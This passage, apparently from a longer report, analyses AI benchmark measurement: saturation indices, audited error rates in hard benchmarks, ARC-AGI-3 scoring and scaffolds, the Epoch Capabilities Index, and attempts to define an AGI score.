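The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. The effective number of questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the square root of the actual number. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top scores were 99.2% and 98.2%. Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 22, so the standard error is 3.4 points, $R$ is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

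Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks. They found that 29 had high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or above. They also compared benchmarks with different designs.

| Property of the benchmark | Relation to saturation |
|---|---|
| More questions | lower saturation |
| Greater age | higher: 42.9% saturated among those up to two years old, 54.5% among those over five |
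| Questions curated by experts | lower at comparable ages |
| Questions kept private | no clear difference |
| Free-form answers instead of multiple choice | no clear difference |
| Varied wording instead of templates | no clear difference |
| Several languages instead of English only | lower, but these benchmarks were also younger |
| Many citations | higher, but not significantly so after allowing for age |

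A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together, although the age trend was not statistically significant by itself. They think developers repeatedly optimise for a fixed target until the best scores converge, but they acknowledge that they can't establish the cause from their data. Models also improve for other reasons, so scores on an old test would approach the maximum even if nobody had trained for it.

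Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, far too few to show that keeping questions private makes no difference. It is still plausible that secrecy can't prevent saturation, since it stops systems from memorising answers but not from getting better. The benefit of size is partly built into the index, because the formula for the standard error includes the number of questions. A larger benchmark therefore gets a lower index even if its scores are identical.

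### How much the index depends on its assumptions

The square root is the most questionable part of the index. Akhtar and colleagues use it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors. Real evaluations are noisier than the textbook formula implies, since leaderboards differ in prompts and settings. But it is not obvious why this noise should make 500 questions count as 22 and 2,500 count as 50.

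The table below shows the index for five of the study's cases, recalculated with the actual number of questions. LiveBench is a regularly updated general test, LiveCodeBench covers programming, and TruthfulQA checks for common misconceptions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields.

| Benchmark | Gap from first to fifth, in points | Published index | $R$ with all questions | Index with all questions |
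|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.001 |

MATH-500 drops from "very high" saturation to "low", but the new label is no better than the old one. If five models have the same ability, luck alone will spread their scores out, giving an average $R$ of about 1.6. That corresponds to an index of 0.07, so a benchmark would be rated as barely saturated even if its top five models were identical. MATH-500's $R$ of 1.4 is below that average, so its top five models are indistinguishable. The same is true of LiveBench. On the other three benchmarks, the gap between first and fifth is larger than luck would normally produce, although the study counts LiveCodeBench among the 29.

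Akhtar and colleagues tested this assumption themselves. When they used the actual number of questions, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. This makes the order fairly trustworthy, but not the count of 29. Using the actual number of questions can only lower that count, because it always gives a larger $R$.

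The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model always reaches it, however low its score. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are around 79%, a result the researchers describe as stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have many solvable questions left.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) combines three measures, weighted nearly equally, into a score for each benchmark, covering 158 benchmarks and 117 models. The measures are how well the benchmark spreads out models' scores, how much room is left below a perfect score (with a small allowance for how fast scores are rising), and how widely developers of capable models report results on it. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first with 0.68, while GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, ranked 140th with 0.22.

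This index is a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are still in use, but a poor guide to which ones can separate the best models. Popularity makes up nearly a third of the grade. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scores only 0.12 out of 1 for remaining room for improvement, yet it ranks 16th because so many developers report it. The measure of spread counts two models as different if the gap between their scores exceeds 2% of the range of observed scores. When scores bunch together, that range shrinks, so a smaller gap is enough to count as a difference. All four models with results on HumanEval, an old programming test, count as different from one another. The index also treats unanswerable questions as room for improvement, which raises the grade of any benchmark with a faulty answer key.

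### Error rates in hard benchmarks

Recent audits of hard benchmarks have found error rates far above 3%. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) had experts check all of Humanity's Last Exam. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) recruited physicists to examine six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of the same exam. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports corrections to FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a mathematician hours. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a benchmark of real software bugs, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks use hidden software tests as the answer key.

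| Benchmark | Questions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | all 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| Its physics part | those GPT-5.6-Sol failed, out of 202 | 86 defective |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of materials) | all 50 | 30 defective |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 56 of 70 | 21 defective |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | 147 corrected or removed (42%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 often-failed tasks out of 500 | 59.4% defective |
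| SWE-Bench Pro | all 731 | 27% to 34% broken |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The 1,143 revisions to Humanity's Last Exam include some that only corrected a question's accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Repairs raised models' scores by about 8 to 12 points on the whole exam and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a corrected problem or answer. The ratio of these gains suggests that about a quarter of the questions had a fault that affected scoring. That is close to an earlier estimate by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. For SWE-bench Verified, the auditors chose tasks that models often failed, where faults are likely to be common, but their finding still means that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are defective. Auditors can also disagree about the same tasks. *SWE-bench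 Pro is even worse*, an independent review, puts the unsolvable share of SWE-Bench Pro at 15% to 24%.

The people who run a benchmark can badly underestimate its errors. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, also from Epoch AI, reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version a month later addressed errors in 42%.

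Errors on this scale can produce a false plateau. If 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, a system that hasn't seen the answers can pass only about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this apparent slowdown occurred just below that limit. A system can exceed the limit if it has seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

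Defective tasks can also be too easy. About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best score reached 80.3%, partly because some of the tests accept incomplete solutions.

Benchmark errors distort rankings most when they affect some models more than others. On PHYBench, a set of physics exercises, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%. Ansari and colleagues found that the automatic grader often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ instead of the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. After corrections, the two models scored 90.2% and 89.9%. The corrected comparison slightly favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because the physicists looked for faulty questions only among those it had failed, but the original 20-point gap clearly came mostly from grading errors.

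In other cases, repairing a benchmark makes the difference between models easier to see. On CritPt, the same two models scored 32.3% and 17.7% before the audit and 87.5% and 54.6% after it. Using the formula from the 200-item example, the $z$-score for the gap rises from about 2.0 to 4.0, even though the number of questions fell from 70 to 54. Some of the gap may come from tools, which GPT-5.6-Sol had in the corrected test and Gemini did not. Even so, bad grading had obscured a large difference between the models on a benchmark that seemed too hard for all models.

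Answers to harder questions are also harder to grade. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges graded the same answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. For one model, the judges' verdicts differed by 3.3 points on the easiest problems and 12 points on the hardest. The choice of judge also changed which model came first. Mathematicians examined 100 disagreements and set aside 14 caused by faults in the problems or answer keys. The older of the two judges was wrong in 96.4% of the rest.

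### What harder questions can repair

Harder questions solve the problem in the 200-item example. If the tester replaces the items with 200 of difficulty 6, the systems at abilities 5 and 7 have expected scores of 27% and 73%, and the $z$-score rises from 0.9 to 10.4. But if the new items are too hard, the problem returns. At difficulty 12, both systems fail almost every item, and the $z$-score is 0.9 again.

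The useful range moves up as systems improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build this into an economic model in which an item's value peaks when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems and falls as developers become familiar with it. They assume that the cost of writing such items rises at an increasing rate because ever fewer experts can write them. The audits make this assumption plausible, since even specialists often got the answers wrong, but it may not hold where a computer can check the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures and accept only proofs or disproofs that pass a proof-checking program, so they need no answer key. GPT-6 Astra did best of the five systems they tested, scoring 3%, or about two problems. The test can therefore hardly rank current systems, though it has ample room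 to measure progress in future ones.

Harder questions cannot fix a faulty answer key or a weak grader. Those problems need audits, and statistics can help by flagging suspicious questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses unusual patterns in models' answers to detect invalid questions, but warns that such patterns do not always mean a question is invalid and that the statistics can miss faults such as cultural ambiguity. Corrections can matter as much as new questions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a database-query benchmark in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

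Harder questions also cannot place a system on a human scale. That still requires testing people, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the curve alone cannot show where the median human falls. Suppose the median adult has ability 0. On the 200 items of difficulty 6 that separate the two strongest systems well, this person would get half a question right on average, and their score would reveal almost nothing about how far below the systems they are.

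A tester could use a chain of overlapping tests, each a little harder than the last, to measure the distance between a system and the median adult, but only if every test measures the same ability. If the easy tests mostly measure reading and the hard ones mostly measure mathematics, a system's position at the top of the scale shows how good it is at mathematics, and the number of units between it and the median adult has no clear meaning.

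## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

Most benchmarks measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He says developers can make a system skilled at any one task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with many other skills, but a chess program may have no such abilities.

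His definition takes account of the range of tasks, how far each one differs from what the system has met before (its *generalisation difficulty*), the knowledge the system started with (its *priors*) and the practice it needed (its *experience*). In outline, each task that a system masters counts towards its intelligence in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

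Suppose two programs both win 90% of their games of a new card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million. The first learned far more efficiently, unless its programmers had given it the winning strategy. A tester who sees only the win rates doesn't know how much each program practised or what strategy it was given, and so cannot work out how efficiently it learned. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's argument about capacity and exposure also depends on facts about training that such a tester lacks.

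Chollet still thinks a behavioural test can help if its tasks need almost no prior knowledge, come with very few examples and are new to the system. He designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark this way.

### From puzzles to games

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid at most 30 cells wide and high. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. It might mirror the grid or change all cells of one colour to another. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong (Pfister and Jud, 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*).

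ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but combines several steps in each rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the series.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

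ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an OpenAI model played tu93, a maze-like game, in a special setup that let it write and run its own programs.

1. The model began with navigation and wrote a program to solve the maze.
2. The maze contains guards, so the model added a program with the rules of combat.
3. There are also patrols that move around, and a third program modelled their movements.
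4. A fourth program compared the model's predictions with what appeared on the screen, which exposed mistakes in its picture of the game.

The designers also check that players can't win by luck instead of this kind of learning. In another game, ls20, a random player wins the opening level once in 355 tries, which the designers accept because opening levels serve as tutorials. Later levels must remain unsolved after a million steps of random play.

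### Counting actions against human play

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a system succeeds and how many actions it takes. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

Ten members of the public try each game without any preparation. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline, $h$. (If there are two in the middle, it takes the one who used more actions.) A system that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

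$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115%, which makes up for small losses on other levels of the same game. A system scores zero on any level it fails.

Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is $(1+2+3+4\times0.25)/15$, or about 47%. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. The final result is the average over all games.

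In Chollet's terms, the number of actions measures the experience a system gathers during the game, but not what it learned in training.

### From under 1% to a perfect score

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of that year, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%, a result verified by ARC Prize. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

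Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score for it. In the *standard setup*, a model carries forward only the visible notes it saves. The *provider adapter* also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit the model's working memory. The table combines ARC Prize's own figures with scores from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and the news site The Decoder.

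| Date in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

All four frontier models scored below 1% at launch, with Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In November, Mowshowitz gave a figure of 79% for Fable 5.2.

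### The model and its scaffold

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because of the *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap in September. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the higher score to the scaffold.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on both the model and its scaffold. In July, OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model than GPT-6 Astra, keep its reasoning and condense its history. This tripled its score, but only to 38.3%, though perhaps on a different set of games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the same features.

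It is less clear which setup is fairer. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's poor results to the official setup. In the game cd82, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are open to all users, were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are reported along with the cost. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to treat every company's models alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

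The standard setup also leaves more room to separate systems. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Some of the extra spread may reflect the quality of the model's notes more than its ability to learn. The model scored only half as high at the "low" setting as at "none", which would be surprising if the test measured reasoning alone.

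Even in the standard setup, rankings are uncertain because there are few games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55. If each game were scored all or nothing, the standard error of the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 8 points. Their 11-point gap is 1.3 times that, which is too little to show that Fable 5.2 is better. The true error may be smaller, since both models play the same games and can earn partial marks. By the same calculation, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is nearly five standard errors.

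Scaffolds that people design for particular games can have even larger effects. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it. In a scaffold by Zeng and colleagues, a model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them against what happens in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with this scaffold and 13.3% without it, though the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result.

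Opus 4.6 therefore had more of the necessary ability than its launch score of 0.5% suggests. Before using a model's failures to rule out a capability level, a tester has to check that a different scaffold would not remove those failures.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple way to do this. Developers have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret test puzzles are no longer unfamiliar to the model, even though none has leaked.

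The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received puzzles as plain numbers. The model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's colour code does, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

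Specialised systems can reach high scores through preparation. The agents in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), built on a compressed open model, scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on limited hardware and without internet access. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2, about twelve times o3's 2025 score, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. It is hard to believe that this model is closer to general intelligence than o3 was.

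Pfister and Jud have a related objection to ARC-AGI-1. A program can try a huge number of combinations of simple operations and check each one against the example grids before it answers. They argue that o3 did essentially this, at an estimated cost of $346,000, and that no one can test solutions in advance for most problems in the physical world.

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 partly as a reply to such criticism. Trial and error now uses up actions. Only 25 games are public, and they are easier than the 110 private ones and deliberately unlike them. Official scores exclude systems built specially for the games. A model that practises on some games and then masters quite different ones has still generalised.

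These precautions work better against special scaffolds than against special training. The foundation can refuse to list a handmade agent, but it can't inspect the training data of a closed commercial model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much practice on similar games contributed to the rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in the standard setup, so the experience term in Chollet's ratio is still unknown. The first scores on a new version are the least likely to reflect preparation, but they can understate what a model could do with a better scaffold, as happened with Opus 4.6.

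### Performance above the human baseline

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not be able to solve them all, so a system that scores 100% has done better than the median member of the public probably would.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is evidence that it performs above the ordinary human level on these games, although ARC Prize did not select its participants for skill at puzzles. The result also depends on measuring efficiency by actions rather than cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost about 340 dollars per game, whereas human participants earned about 18 dollars for each game they solved.

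The official score hides most of this advantage. A system that matches the baseline on every level gets 100%, and so does one that needs only half as many actions. The action counts can still separate these two systems, but only up to a point, because each level requires a minimum number of actions. If the shortest route through a maze takes 20 moves, even a perfect player needs those 20, plus any moves it takes to discover the rules.

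The choice of games is a more serious limit. The foundation drops or reworks any game that fewer than two of its ten testers can finish, which removes the tasks that would best separate superhuman systems from each other. In item response theory terms, all the difficulties lie within the human range, so systems far above that range will all score near the maximum.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. If some of those tasks are too hard for every human tester, superhuman systems could still get different scores on the test, but there would be no human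 action count to compare them with on those tasks.

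## Scales that join many benchmarks or rest on human populations

A single benchmark can distinguish systems only within a limited range of ability, and researchers have tried two ways of building longer scales. One is to join many benchmarks statistically, so that harder tests distinguish systems that are too capable for easier ones to separate. The other is to define each point on the scale by the share of people who could do as well.

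### How the Epoch index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the curve from item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark, $s$, as

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Epoch publishes the capability, $C$, as the model's ECI score. $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope, $a$, works like an item's discrimination.

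Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the first ARC-AGI benchmark has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to scores near the current frontier.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
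| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it barely separates models at 166 and 174, which differ by seven points on WeirdML. A scale that covers a wide range of capability therefore needs benchmarks whose scores rise gradually with capability, as well as benchmarks at many levels of difficulty.

Few models have been tested on every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. In an invented example of this link, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the old one has a difficulty of 130.

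1. On the old test, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 88%. This gives P a capability of 130 and Q a capability of 150.
2. Q also takes the new test and scores 27%, which puts the new test's difficulty at 160.
3. Model R takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is 170.

R is 40 points above P, although they took no test in common. Neither test alone would have measured that distance well, because R would probably score 98% on the old test and P about 5% on the new one.

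Epoch's software estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so any new result can change all of them. Suppose Q scores 92% instead of 88% when the old test is rerun. Q's estimated capability rises to about 154, the new test's difficulty to 164, and R's capability to 174, which is four points higher than before even though R wasn't retested.

The links between benchmarks are weakest at the top of the scale, where few models have done well on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a hard test and a very hard one can both produce a score of 2%.

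### Scores and their margins of error

As with any item response curve, the predictions stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties shift by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match. Epoch therefore has to choose the scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation includes no human scores, so no ECI score corresponds to the median human or to AGI.

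Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals with the scores. The following come from its data on progress up to the summer of 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
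| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The index clearly separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, and GPT-5 from Fable 5, but it can't put the last four models in order. A gap of one point between models with margins of about three points is no evidence of a difference. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, though, because models scored on the same tests share some of the same errors. The top models have wider intervals than o3, partly because they are further from the two fixed points.

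Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 169 points each, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 166 each. The newsletter's 11 November edition reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied. Hong (2026) names these two models as the index's leaders in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

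Another Epoch article, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives two of the October models lower scores, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. The article is undated, but it ranks Astra alone in first place, so it probably appeared before Opus 5.5 tied with Astra. Epoch AI warns that refitting can shift scores slightly even for models with no new data, which may explain why both models scored two or three points higher in October.

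These shifts can mislead anyone who compares scores from different dates. Gemini 4 Argon's 166 in the October newsletter is three points behind Astra's score in the same edition, a gap of between two and three months of progress at the recent rate. Lee's article gives Astra 166, so comparing that score with Argon's October score would suggest a tie.

### Mathematics and software scores

Epoch also calculates scores for single fields. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from only its results in mathematics or in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. This model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere.

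Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 in software. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software but was two points behind Astra overall. If the software difference was real, a company that used the general ranking to choose between them for writing code would have chosen the weaker model. Field scores are noisier than general ones because they can rest on as few as two benchmarks.

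The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch calculates the cybersecurity score by adding 34 of them and fitting the scale again. Mantell and Stewart give a score of 171 on this version for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but they urge caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in programming suggest that, relative to other AI models, it is stronger in mathematics. They don't show that it is better at mathematics than at programming by human standards, because, as Epoch AI explains, the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI on average, not for people. If all language models were superb at algebra and hopeless at reading clocks, a model slightly worse than the others at algebra and slightly better at reading clocks would get a higher score for clocks.

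The field scores can't show which field is advancing faster either, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models went from school algebra to research mathematics over two years, but only from short programs to slightly longer ones, the typical score would still rise by the same amount in both fields.

### One capability or several

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture a model's capabilities, but they chose one for simplicity and then checked how much it could predict. They measured this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a prediction accounts for. Predicting a model's results from its position on the scale gave an average $R^2$ of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

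They also tested the scale against an external measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability on the scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. This supports the scale's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A scale that only reflected the quirks of its own benchmarks should not predict results on a different kind of test so well.

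The studies cover a huge range of ability, so their evidence is less reassuring for models of similar strength. Suppose each model's skill in mathematics is its general ability plus a speciality, which varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points. Across a few years of models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, so it would account for $15^2/(15^2+3^2)$, or 96%, of the variation in mathematics. Among the current leaders, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. If specialities vary as much as before, its share would then fall to $2^2/(2^2+3^2)$, or 31%.

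Real models show such specialities. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trained its models more heavily for code and Google DeepMind more heavily for images.

The methods psychologists use to study human intelligence have also produced mixed results. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of this pattern. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension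 and core language modelling) explained the results better than one.

The two findings are compatible, because factors can be distinct and still rise together. A larger model trained on more data, for example, is usually better at both reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their general factor is something like intelligence or, as they suggest, mainly achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill. Finding a general factor therefore doesn't resolve Subasioglu and Subasioglu's objection that benchmark scores mix capacity with exposure.

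A composite score also depends on which tests it includes. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines a different set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On individual tests, GPT-6.2 Astra led in scientific research workflows, robotics and building interactive 3D scenes, while Fable 5.2 led in factual knowledge and a set of hard physics problems. Giving more weight to robotics and less to knowledge could reverse the order. The same index puts Opus 5.5 about two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although the two have the same score on Epoch's scale.

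A single number therefore summarises the difference between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 well, because Fable 5.2 is better at nearly everything, but it is a poor way to choose between two leading models. Epoch's scale is useful for the boundary between AGI and ASI because it has no maximum, so it can keep separating systems as long as harder benchmarks exist and enough models have taken them. However, it cannot show where on the scale AGI or ASI begins.

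### A score for AGI

A scale meant to locate AGI has to include people in some form. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. A system attempts a battery of tasks for each ability and can earn up to ten points per ability, with a total of 100 meaning AGI.

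| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
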